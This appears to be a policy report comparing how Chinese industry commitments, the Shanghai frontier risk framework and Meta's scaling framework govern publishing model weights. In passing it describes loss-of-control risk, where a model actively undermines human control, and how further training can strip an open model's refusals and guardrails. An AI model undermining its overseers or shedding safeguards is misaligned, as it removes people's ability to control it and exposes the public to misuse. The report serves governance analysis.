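# Open-weight release decisions in Chinese frontier AI risk frameworks and industry safety commitments

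## How weights are released and what a release threshold would require

A trained AI model is, in practice, a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers many times until the outputs are good enough. Anyone who has the file can run and modify the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and several of the most capable open-weight models come from China. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) placed two Chinese developers of such models, DeepSeek and Moonshot, close behind the American frontier.

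Nobody can recall model weights once others have copied them. Publication is therefore a developer's last chance to withhold a dangerous capability, so a safety rule for open-weight models must apply at or before that point. The Chinese safety documents that might contain such a rule come from four organisations and date from December 2024 or later.

The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) is a Chinese industry body under the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The first seventeen companies signed the AIIA's AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (the Shanghai framework) in July 2025 and a second version in July 2026. Concordia AI works on AI safety and governance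 and describes itself as an independent social enterprise. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University and develops the GLM models. In November 2026, staff from Z.ai and Concordia AI wrote a companion for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It goes through the Shanghai framework stage by stage and assesses which of its measures still work when the developer no longer controls the model.

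### Open weights and open source

People often call open-weight models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. In software, open source means that anyone can read, change and redistribute the code. A comparable AI release would include the training data and training code as well as the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the data and code. Without them, an outsider can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

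The missing parts matter little for misuse, because the weights are the product of the expensive training run and anyone who has them can train the model further for their own purposes. A licence may forbid some purposes, but a developer has few means of enforcing it. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited such use.

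### Release modes and the controls that go with them

In a hosted service the weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface (API). Gated access limits use to people whom the developer has vetted. They may work on the developer's servers or, in a looser version, receive a copy of the weights. In a staged release the developer opens access step by step, with checks between the steps, before making the weights public. The modes differ in what the developer can still do when something goes wrong:

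| Release mode | Monitoring | Account bans | Filters on requests and answers | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Developer can log and review use | Yes | Developer runs them | Developer can switch the model off or restore an older one |
| Gated access on the developer's servers | Yes, with known users | Yes, after vetting at the door | Developer runs them and may relax them for trusted users | Yes |
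| Gated download | Only what recipients report | Developer can refuse further downloads | Recipients can remove them | By agreement only |
| Staged release, before weights are public | Depends on the current step | Depends on the current step | Depends on the current step | Developer can stop before the next step |
| Public weights | None over downloaded copies | None | Anyone can remove them | None |

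Hosting gives a developer only partial control. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples), and Tse and colleagues note that this can override its guardrails. Providers also see little of what customers build with the model's answers. But a provider can close an account when it discovers abuse, and can correct a flaw for every user at once. When weights are public, a corrected version helps only the people who choose to install it.

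After release, the developer still controls its own hosted copy of the model, if it runs one. Platforms such as Hugging Face and ModelScope, where people find and download weights, can check identities or take a page down, but they cannot control files that users have already saved. Tse and colleagues add that altered copies often reappear on these platforms without the original restrictions on use. The developer's remaining protection is any safety training built into the weights, which others may be able to undo with further training.

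A model's size also offers some protection against misuse. Serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk at the frontier to lie mainly with well-resourced actors. But large models are getting easier to run. According to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*, two Apple desktop computers can run Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. A capable team also needs to remove a model's safeguards only once, since it can upload the altered version for everyone else.

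### Why the order of testing and release matters

A developer can publish withheld weights later, but has "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it, once they are published. Wrongly withholding a harmless model therefore only delays its benefits, while a dangerous model that is released remains a danger for as long as people keep copies.

A threshold for releasing weights is useful only if the developer tests the model before release, and the tests have to measure what other people could get the model to do, which may be much more than it does with its safeguards on. The threshold also needs a margin for error, because users find better prompts, tools and training methods after a model comes out, and its dangerous capabilities may then exceed the level the developer measured. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that, under the European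 Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should include a safety margin to allow for such improvements, weak testing and safeguards that fail. It also finds that companies' own thresholds often lack such a margin.

### What publishing weights is good for

Despite these risks, releasing weights has benefits that a hosted service cannot fully match. With the weights, outside researchers can check a developer's claims, and security testers can attack the model with the same tools that real attackers would use. Some research on how models work internally requires direct access to them. A hospital or a ministry can run the model on its own machines without sending sensitive data to a provider, and engineers can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Smaller firms can build on a strong model without paying to train one, which weakens the position of the few companies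 that can afford to train their own.

The size of these benefits is hard to establish. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of open-weight models and had to infer it from research on open science and open-source software. Not every benefit depends on public weights. Vetted researchers can inspect a model under gated access, and Tse and colleagues argue that staged and gated forms of release keep much of the value of openness. Local deployment is harder to allow while withholding the weights, because the user needs a copy.

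### Four questions for a safety document

A promise to release models responsibly can mean almost anything. To find out whether a document would keep a particular weight file off the internet, a reader needs answers to four questions:

1. Does the document define a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers a stated action by the developer?
2. Does it treat publishing weights as a decision distinct from deployment?
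3. Does crossing the threshold require the developer to withhold the weights?
4. Does the document bind anyone, and can outsiders check?

Some AI companies' safety policies include capability thresholds or conditions for halting deployment, but not both. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, none of them Chinese. Seven had both elements, Magic and xAI had only thresholds, and Naver had only conditions for halting deployment. The comparison dates from March 2025, and at least one of the twelve, Meta, has rewritten its policy since.

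The distinction between publishing and deploying matters because the usual terms blur it. Ziosi and colleagues, for instance, count the release of standalone models, applications and services as deployment. If a rule refers only to deployment in this broad sense, a developer can satisfy it with filters on its servers. The developer could later publish the same weights without the filters, and the rule would not clearly require a new decision.

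Ziosi and colleagues describe two ways developers use thresholds. Some use them as tripwires, with outcomes such as "do not release". Others use them as ladders, where each level requires stronger safeguards and the model can be released once these are in place. A ladder can still prevent weight release if it requires safeguards that cannot be met when weights are public. The Shanghai framework has red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for early warnings, and the action attached to each line is the important part for weight release.

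Even a strict release rule has little effect if the developer can ignore it without being noticed. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, and that outsiders could not verify whether a company followed its own framework. Publishing the weights helps only partly, because anyone can then test the model but the release cannot be undone. A useful check therefore requires outside access before release, or at least a published account of the developer's tests.

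### Meta's release rule

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* explicitly links a model's release mode to its measured capability. The current text is version 2, dated 7 April 2026, which Tse and colleagues still cited in November. Meta first tests a model without safeguards for its potential to contribute to catastrophes involving cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, or loss of human control over AI. It then rates the risk as moderate or lower, high, or critical. A model rates high if its deployment could be a material factor in one of the scenarios Meta has described. Meta may then deploy it "only if sufficient mitigations are defined, implemented and validated" to bring the risk down to moderate or lower.

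Meta lists five kinds of deployment, including "open release", the publication of weights. The test depends on the kind of deployment, so a model can pass for hosted use but fail for open release. For a hosted model, Meta considers attackers who try to trick the model through the API. For open weights, it also considers attackers who can train the model further, and Meta itself trains the model in the dangerous field to estimate how capable others could make it.

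Meta's cyber rules tie decisions to test scores. Meta gives the model simple hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high for the planned kind of deployment and does not go ahead until it has run harder tests. One complete attack on a simulated corporate network without setting off standard alarms, for example, would confirm the rating.

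This rule requires withholding weights only indirectly. If no safeguard survives further training, a high-risk model does not meet the condition for open release, and its weights have to stay private. However, Meta decides what counts as sufficient. In its worked example for biology, the model must refuse or respond safely to at least 80% of the requests in a test set, and to 40% when testers use typical attacks. Meta says it may raise these thresholds for riskier deployments, but the example gives no separate figure for open weights, even though further training can remove refusals.

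Version 1.1 of what Meta then called the Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025) was blunter, attaching "Do not release" to high risk and "Stop development" to critical risk. These labels now read "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with Mitigations". The practical difference is smaller than the wording suggests, because Meta already told staff in the old version to reduce a high risk to moderate. Meta has also lowered the main trigger, so a model no longer has to be the essential factor in a scenario, only a material one. Meta called the revision more rigorous in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). That description fits the trigger and disclosure better than the default, which has moved from halting release or development towards continuing with mitigations.

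Meta adopted the rule voluntarily and can amend it. Its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a model. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues criticised Meta for publishing its most advanced weights without any public assessment against its framework. Meta now promises to publish a report for every closed or open release, with redactions where it considers them necessary, and to update the report when a model moves from closed deployment to open release.

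Such an update matters because a finding about a hosted model does not carry over to its weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the remaining risk acceptable for use within Meta AI, the company's own service. On 15 October 2026, Meta published weights from the same family, announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), but kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, relaying Bloomberg, reports Alexandr Wang of Meta's explanation that the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. The article quotes no test result for the choice. Meta kept Muse Wonder's weights private under this general practice, which does not commit it to do the same with its next model.

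## The December 2024 industry commitments and what signatories published afterwards

The nearest Chinese equivalent to the release rule Meta wrote for its own models is a set of collective commitments. On 24 December 2024, seventeen companies endorsed the AIIA's AI Safety Commitments, six undertakings on how to organise, test and disclose safety work. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) called them the strongest collective position Chinese industry had yet taken on AI safety, though one without binding enforcement.

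### The six commitments

AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the English text, describes the commitments as industry self-regulation and a code of conduct open to oversight by all stakeholders. Under Commitment I, a company appoints a leader responsible for AI safety, sets up a specialist team and manages risk throughout development and deployment. It also promises to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". The six commitments do not mention open source anywhere else.

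In Commitment II, companies promise to have experts test their models rigorously "prior to their release or update", including by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its failures. Tests of large models are to prioritize general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.

The other four commitments are about running a service and informing the public. Commitment III is to protect training data against poisoning (the planting of harmful examples) and to protect users' data with encryption and access controls. Commitment IV is to monitor the hardware and software on which AI systems run, conduct regular penetration tests and plan how to respond to incidents. Commitment V is to disclose a model's capabilities, areas of application, limits and risks. Commitment VI is to promote safety research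 on new applications such as robots and agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision).

Much of this has little effect once the weights are public, because encryption and monitoring cover only the developer's own servers. Documentation under Commitment V can be distributed with the weights, but it only informs the next user. If the commitments restrain the publication of weights at all, they do so through the baselines, the open-source clause and pre-release testing.

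### Whether a "baseline" is a threshold

CAICT's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025) gives the Chinese text of the commitments as revised in July 2025. The English version of the revision keeps the 2024 clauses on baselines and open source almost word for word, so the Chinese is a good guide to the 2024 clauses as well. Companies promise to set 符合实际需求的安全风险基线, literally "safety risk baselines that fit actual needs", which the English loosely translates as "realistic". The Chinese phrase doesn't specify whose needs the baselines should fit or who judges those needs.

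The word for baseline is 基线 (*jixian*), while a threshold is usually called 阈值 (*yuzhi*). CAICT, the institute that drafted the commitments, uses both in its report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). It uses *yuzhi* when it describes METR's work on the capability levels at which AI could cause severe harm, and *jixian* when it advises developers to set safety requirements at the planning stage, together with a common security architecture and entry standards. In the passage advising developers, a baseline is a set of minimum requirements that a product has to meet.

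But the two meanings can overlap. CAICT also uses *jixian* in its account of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy by which OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities. CAICT says the framework combines four risk levels with "safety baseline requirements" and allows deployment only of models at medium risk or below. Such a baseline would function as a threshold, because crossing it has a stated consequence.

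The Chinese text permits a capability threshold but does not require one. A signatory would keep its promise whether its baseline was a release threshold, a list of banned topics, or a minimum score on a content test. The commitments also do not specify what a company must do in response to the result.

The open-source clause is a little more precise in Chinese than in English. It reads 开源时采取相应的安全措施 ("when open-sourcing, take corresponding safety measures"). The word "when" ties the measures to the act of release, so open-sourcing carries its own duties. Because "corresponding" comes directly after the clause on baselines, it can be read as requiring measures proportionate to the risk. Even on that generous reading, the clause takes the release for granted and does not address cases where a company should not open-source a model.

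The clause also does not specify the measures, and CAICT's later report shows how hard it is to find good ones. CAICT writes that simple back-end protections and governance methods are difficult to apply to open-source AI, and that companies building services on another developer's open model often know too little about its data and parameters. These companies can add filters or an external knowledge base afterwards, but CAICT considers these ineffective at preventing the risks inside the model. That leaves the developer's work before publication as the main protection. CAICT's advice for that stage includes cleaning the training data, training the model to answer safely and red-teaming it. None of its recommendations makes publishing the weights conditional on a test result.

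The testing clause is firmer. In the Chinese text, companies promise to red-team models before they 发布 (publish or release) or update them. The verb is broad enough to cover both publishing weights and launching a hosted service, so a company that did either with a new model without any red-teaming would break the promise. It is less clear whether a company that tested a model before hosting it must test again before publishing the same weights months later. The clause also does not require companies to test a retrained copy of the model, as Meta does before an open release.

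Commitment II gives priority to healthcare, finance and law, where a wrong answer can hurt a customer. Testing in these fields shows whether a model is reliable enough to use, but a model can pass and still be very good at finding software vulnerabilities. CAICT says that its own shared test suite, the AI Safety Benchmark, has more than a million test items and over twenty attack methods, covering legal and ethical bottom lines, data security, and social ethics. A 2025 update added a "frontier" dimension. Such a suite can show a great deal about how a model responds to hostile prompts, but the commitments do not tie any score on it to a release decision.

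### What Seoul asked for and the Chinese text left out

Seven months earlier, the British and South Korean governments had obtained the Seoul Commitments from sixteen companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* highlighted a promise "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy models whose risks the companies cannot sufficiently mitigate. According to MLex (2025), each company is meant to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses its general models and when it may not deploy one. The company sets the threshold at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, tries to keep the risk below it with safeguards, and promises to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot.

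The two sets of commitments compare as follows:

| Subject | AIIA commitments, December 2024 | Seoul Commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | A responsible leader, a specialist team, risk management throughout | Accountable safety governance |
| Testing | Red-teaming before release or update, with priority on reasoning and everyday sectors | Red-teaming to identify severe threats |
| Limit on risk | Baselines that fit actual needs | Thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable |
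| Action at the limit | None stated | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold |
| Open source | "Appropriate" safety measures | No separate clause |
| Data and infrastructure | A detailed commitment on each | Less detailed |
| Disclosure | Capabilities, limits, risks and safety practices | Capabilities and limits, plus a published safety framework |
| Research | Safety of new applications, AI for good | Risks of large models, use of frontier models on global problems |

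The best-known reading of the Chinese text is Singer's (2025) Carnegie Endowment article, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. Singer stressed the text's similarities to the Seoul commitments, including promises on red-teaming, transparency and internal organisation that sometimes use identical language. He thought the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese ones, and that China often prepares to join an international effort by first launching a domestic version in its own political vocabulary. He cited as a precedent the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced about two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023.

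Singer noted that the Seoul commitments centre on red lines and what companies do when they reach them, whereas the Chinese commitments have more on data and infrastructure and a specific line on open source. He suggested that China might see red lines as too restrictive because it wants AI to lift its economy, especially when the government was trying to show that its crackdown on technology companies was over. Concordia AI also found that the Seoul commitments put more emphasis on critical risk thresholds.

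The convergence therefore covers procedure (who is responsible, who tests and what the company publishes) but not the decision that follows a bad test result. CAICT's summary of the Seoul commitments in its 2026 report has the same gap. It describes a promise by signatories to complete specified tests before release, but leaves out the thresholds and the promise not to deploy.

The Seoul commitments also have a weakness for open-weight models. Their rule refers only to developing and deploying, so a company can publish the weights of a model it already hosts without making a new decision. The Chinese commitments mention open-sourcing specifically but set no limit on it. A release rule for weights would need to combine a limit like Seoul's with the Chinese text's explicit reference to open-sourcing.

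### Who signed, and who publishes weights

The seventeen first signatories include most of the large names in Chinese AI:

- the technology groups Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and Volcano Engine, the cloud business of ByteDance;
- the language-model start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI;
- the older AI companies iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm;
- the security company 360, China Mobile, and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom.

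AGORA's copy gives registered names, some of them in literal translation, so DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu.

The open-source clause applies to at least five signatories that publish weights as a normal part of their business. China Daily names DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen series and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large among the open-weight models that have narrowed the gap with leading closed ones. MLex describes 01.AI as a specialist in open-source language models, and Z.ai publishes the weights of its GLM models, including GLM-5.3, which it released in stages in 2026.

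The most notable company missing from the list is Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models and which China Daily places in the same group. Moonshot was already relevant when the list came out, and Singer mentions it alongside DeepSeek as a company whose open reasoning models competed with OpenAI's o1. CAICT counted 22 signatories by January 2026 but did not name the five new ones in its report, so Moonshot may have joined since.

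Far fewer Chinese companies signed the stricter Seoul commitments than the December ones. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen original Seoul signatories. MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, together with Nvidia and the American start-up Magic AI. That brought the total to twenty, the same number that CAICT reported for September 2025, which suggests that no other Chinese company joined in those seven months. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had thus signed both sets of commitments, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent had signed only the December commitments, which contain no thresholds.

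### Disclosure and revision since 2025

According to Concordia AI, CAICT asked signatories to send details of their implementation by 15 March 2025, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety evaluation. It also encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods, and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both link levels of dangerous capability to what the developer does next, an approach the commitments had left out.

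Eighteen companies published disclosures in July 2025, and the Alliance put them on a public website. CAICT counts 43 practices in the disclosures, covering team structures, risk management plans, safety risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. The disclosures are the most tangible result of the commitments so far, because signatories had to describe what they actually did.

The disclosures include baselines, and a release threshold could have been among them, but CAICT's report describes none, although it draws on examples from many companies. For lines that a company should not cross, CAICT uses the example of Alibaba, which has set compliance requirements for personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. It uses OpenAI as its example for the separate question of how much frontier risk a company should accept. CAICT also writes that future testing,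 perhaps with third parties, could help ensure that disclosures are truthful and that the practices work, so the 43 practices are best read as companies' own accounts.

The revision came out on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. CAICT presented it with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions on behalf of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese research bodies that describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The new text, *中国人工智能安全承诺框架*, adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, public education and narrowing the gap in access to AI.

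Commitment VI changed more than the announcement suggests. In 2024, companies promised to assess bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in applications such as agents and robots. The revised version drops these examples, and companies now promise to strengthen the assessment of misuse in frontier fields and to prevent potential misuse in high-risk scenarios. This brings the text closer to the severe harms covered by the Seoul commitments, and promising to "prevent" misuse is stronger than promising to "assess" it. A critic could argue that a company has not prevented misuse if it publishes weights with a known ability to help attackers, although the text does not specify which fields or scenarios count and leaves the baseline and open-source clauses unchanged.

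AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes DeepSeek's absence from this "second round" of commitments as notable. The absence is weak evidence of a retreat, because CAICT's announcement names the institutions that launched the revision but does not list company signatories, and it mentions further work with the companies that had already signed. However, the announcement gives no sign that DeepSeek or any other developer accepted the new wording on misuse.

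The Alliance has since extended the method to agents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that thirteen Chinese companies signed separate commitments on agent safety. OpenClaw is an agent that people can install themselves or run in the cloud. When it raised security concerns, the Alliance focused on cloud providers, collecting good practices and running security tests. That approach does not cover people who run a downloaded model on their own hardware.

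### Frameworks by individual companies and the 2026 index

A company could make up for the commitments' vagueness by publishing a framework that sets a capability level above which it withholds weights. Signatories of the Seoul commitments had already promised frameworks, and MLex reports that observers expected to see them before the Paris summit of February 2025. Later that year, AI Frontiers judged compliance patchy worldwide and concluded that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled its commitments. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), which presents findings of the International AI Safety Report, reports that twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks in 2025 and describes implementation as mixed.

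The most systematic later check is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. It covers nine companies, including Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The institute found that none of these three had published a safety framework, and recommended that each publish a full one. Its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, two years after Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments.

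To reach its grades, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, from company documents, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a survey of 35 questions. Z.ai answered the survey, while Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, against fixed standards rather than against each other. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the domains. The grades for the three Chinese companies, with Meta for comparison, were:

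| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | D+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | C- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | D+ |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | D+ |
| Overall | D- | D- | F | D+ |

The row on safety frameworks is the most relevant to release decisions. One of its four indicators is whether a company has turned its tolerance for risk into measurable thresholds that trigger specific responses. The institute's reviewers received a summary of Chinese law and standards so that companies relying on official rules would not lose marks simply for publishing fewer voluntary documents. Where companies without a framework scored above an F, the institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own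 safety leadership. It gives the same explanation for DeepSeek's F, so small differences between these grades mean little, and the absence of a published framework is the firmer finding.

The institute credited Alibaba Cloud with a safety strategy that has levels in both the team that builds Qwen and the group's security team, and with disclosing its models' misaligned tendencies more openly than its peers. It credited Z.ai with some useful arrangements for responding to incidents and with safety research that had gone into its products. Both companies did better than Meta on current harms, which the index measures mainly through safety benchmarks and the strength of safeguards. These strengths resemble the measures in the AIIA commitments, which include a safety team, a response plan, testing and disclosure. The companies lack a framework with thresholds, which the commitments also omit.

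The institute relies mostly on public information, so its index may miss an internal rule on releasing weights, and it cannot verify what companies claim. The index also covers only three of the AIIA's signatories. Less has been published about the others, and AI Frontiers' judgement of MiniMax and 01.AI dates from 2025.

Since the index closed, Z.ai has released GLM-5.3 in stages, and its staff co-wrote the open-weight framework with Concordia AI in November 2026. Co-writing the framework does not make it company policy, but no other Chinese signatory named here has come as close to publishing an account of when to withhold weights. Other changes have been organisational, such as the new safety department at ByteDance mentioned in the October 2026 headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

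### Participation against precision

The argument for flexible wording is that red lines might have deterred some companies from signing and would have required measurements that the industry did not know how to make. Sixteen of the seventeen signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had not signed the Seoul Commitments when they accepted the Chinese ones. CAICT writes that developers struggle to put abstract principles into practice, that different institutions' safety tests cannot be compared directly, and that the probability of AI being used for biological or chemical weapons is hard to calculate.

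Singer adds that the backing of CAICT's parent ministry gives a voluntary promise more weight in China than it might have elsewhere. Working groups of the AIIA made recommendations and drew up a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer traces China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to that work. On this view, what the ministry may build on the commitments matters more than their current requirements.

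It is unclear how much of the turnout the loose wording explains. Whatever the text contains, an invitation from a domestic body under a ministry is easier to accept, and harder to refuse, than one from the British government. Singer himself notes that the creators of the Seoul Commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and that their absence did not necessarily mean they were uninterested. MiniMax and 01.AI signed the stricter text a few weeks after the looser one, so thresholds did not deter every Chinese company.

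A company can set a capability threshold without knowing how likely an attack is, so the difficulty of measurement is also a weaker excuse than it looks for not setting one. Meta's cyber rule, for instance, is based on how many hacking puzzles a model solves. The threshold is partly arbitrary, but an outsider can see whether the company has kept to it.

A signatory could plausibly claim to have kept all six commitments of 2024 and still release the weights of a dangerous model. Suppose its red team finds that a new model gives an amateur substantial help in attacking a power grid. The company has a safety team and a responsible leader, and it tested the model before release. Its baseline covers illegal content and privacy. It trains the model to refuse requests about power grids, mentions cyber misuse in the documentation and publishes the weights. Within weeks, somebody trains the refusals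 away. Under the revised text, a critic could object that the company did not prevent misuse in a high-risk scenario, but the company could reply that refusal training was its preventive measure.

Under the Seoul commitments, the same company would have had to state in advance what level of cyber risk it considered intolerable, and to hold the model back if its safeguards could not keep the risk below that level. The company would still set the threshold and judge the safeguards itself, perhaps leniently, but it would have to publish its framework, so outsiders could compare the release with what the framework promised.

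Some of the AIIA commitments are testable. It is possible to check whether a company has appointed a safety leader, run a red team before launch or published a model's known limits, and the July 2025 disclosures show that companies can be asked about these things. But no test result would oblige a signatory to keep a model's weights private under the commitments.

Precise wording has not guaranteed compliance either. Z.ai accepted Seoul's thresholds but still had no published framework in June 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached their red lines, some of them because competitors might not do the same. Singer had expected Chinese companies to move towards Western promises, but by mid-2026 several Western companies had moved away from unconditional limits. Outsiders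 could still measure that change against the companies' published frameworks.

The Alliance could add a limit of this kind without rewriting its commitments. Signatories have already promised to set baselines, and CAICT already collects them. CAICT could ask each signatory to state what test result would stop it from publishing a model's weights, and put the answers on the same website as the 43 practices.

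## Thresholds and deployment rules in the Shanghai framework, 2025 to 2026

Under the Shanghai framework of July 2025, a developer assesses how dangerous a model is, places it in a green, yellow or red zone, and follows that zone's deployment rule. Signatories of the AIIA commitments also promise to test their models, but the commitments specify no consequence for a bad result. Whether the Shanghai rules would keep a model's weights private depends largely on whether "deployment" includes releasing them.

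### Earlier work on open models and warning lines

In April 2024, more than a year before the framework's first version, Concordia AI published a Chinese report called 基础模型的负责任开源 ("Responsible Open Sourcing of Foundation Models"). Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which other developers build applications. Tse and colleagues, most of whom work at Concordia AI, still cite the report in 2026 on one benefit of openness, which is that it makes new applications cheaper to develop.

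The yellow line comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (December 2024), which proposes it as a warning threshold below the red lines for extreme risks. A model below the yellow line needs only basic testing, while the developer of a model above it has to provide more rigorous assurance and follow stricter safety protocols. The proposal was meant to complement policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The paper's title refers to the principle that safety should advance as fast as capability, so that progress follows a 45-degree line on a chart of the two.

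The paper also called it essential to build a scientific consensus on the nature of AI risks and where the boundaries should lie. Shanghai AI Laboratory was testing models against yellow lines by July 2025, before there was such a consensus. A year later, Tse and colleagues report, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI was still calling for shared and standardised thresholds. The lines in the Shanghai framework are therefore best read as its authors' judgement of what is dangerous.

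### The six stages

The framework divides risk management into six stages: identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. Tse and colleagues give this list for version 2.0 and use the same order in their companion for open-weight models.

Identification means working out how a model could cause serious harm. The project's website, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, sorts the possibilities into four domains by the source of the threat:

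- Misuse risks come from malicious outsiders who exploit a model's abilities.
- Loss-of-control risks come from a model's own tendency to undermine human control. The framework concentrates on cases where the system does this actively, and less on a gradual decline in human oversight.
- Accident risks come from operators' mistakes or a model's misjudgements in critical infrastructure, where one failure can set off others.
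- Systemic risks come from a mismatch between widely used AI and existing social, economic and legal institutions.

At the threshold stage, the developer adopts red and yellow lines, and at the analysis stage it checks whether a model has crossed them. Tse and colleagues recommend doing this analysis before development and both before and after deployment. At the evaluation stage, the developer uses the findings to place the model in a zone. It then applies mitigations and evaluates the model again, repeating this until the remaining risk is acceptable.

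Because of this loop, a model's zone is provisional. A developer whose model falls in the yellow or red zone can try to reduce the risk and evaluate the model again. The result depends on which safeguards the developer counts in the new evaluation. A filter on a hosted service might lower a model's risk to green for hosted use, but it would not restrict someone who had downloaded the weights.

Governance is about who inside the company makes these judgements. Tse and colleagues say that the governance provisions in version 2.0 concentrate on risk committees, review boards and internal lines of accountability. Neither Shanghai AI Laboratory nor Concordia AI regulates other companies, so a developer sets up such a committee and follows its decisions only if it chooses to adopt the framework.

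### E-T-C analysis

A test score measures how capable a model is, but the damage it could do also depends on who can use it and under what conditions. The framework therefore has developers consider the deployment environment, the threat source and the model's enabling capability together, abbreviated E-T-C.

The deployment environment (E) consists of the field of use, the users, the applicable regulation, the infrastructure that depends on the model, and the available oversight. Tse and colleagues note that a change of environment can alter a model's risk considerably even if its capabilities stay the same. The threat source (T) is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator, a failed connection between two systems, or a goal the model has acquired. The enabling capability (C) is the set of abilities that makes the harm possible when the model runs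 without additional safeguards. Developers should pay particular attention to bottleneck capabilities, the ones that most directly determine whether the harm can happen.

The framework recommends connecting the three with established risk modelling methods. One is the event tree, which breaks a harmful outcome into steps, each with an estimated probability given the steps before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence.

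Suppose that an attacker wants to use a model to break into a company's network. Some invented numbers show how the calculation works. On a hosted service, filters and account bans stop 95% of such attempts, so 5% get through. The model finds a usable flaw in 20% of the remaining cases, and the company's defences fail in 30% of those. The chance that an attempt succeeds is:

0.05 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.003, or 0.3%

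Now suppose that the developer publishes the weights. Nobody can filter or ban a person who runs the model at home, so the first number becomes 1:

1 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6%

Each attempt is twenty times as likely to succeed, even though the model is no better at hacking than before. The number of attempts may also grow, because attackers whom the provider would have turned away can now take part. An attacker who trains the model further could also raise the 20%.

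Under the framework's definitions, publishing a model's weights therefore affects the risk analysis, whether or not the framework has a separate rule for weights. Publishing removes oversight, which is part of E, and gives more people who might do harm access to the model, which is part of T. A developer that applied E-T-C analysis consistently would have to reassess a hosted model before publishing its weights, since two of the three inputs would have changed. The AIIA's testing clause is unclear about this case.

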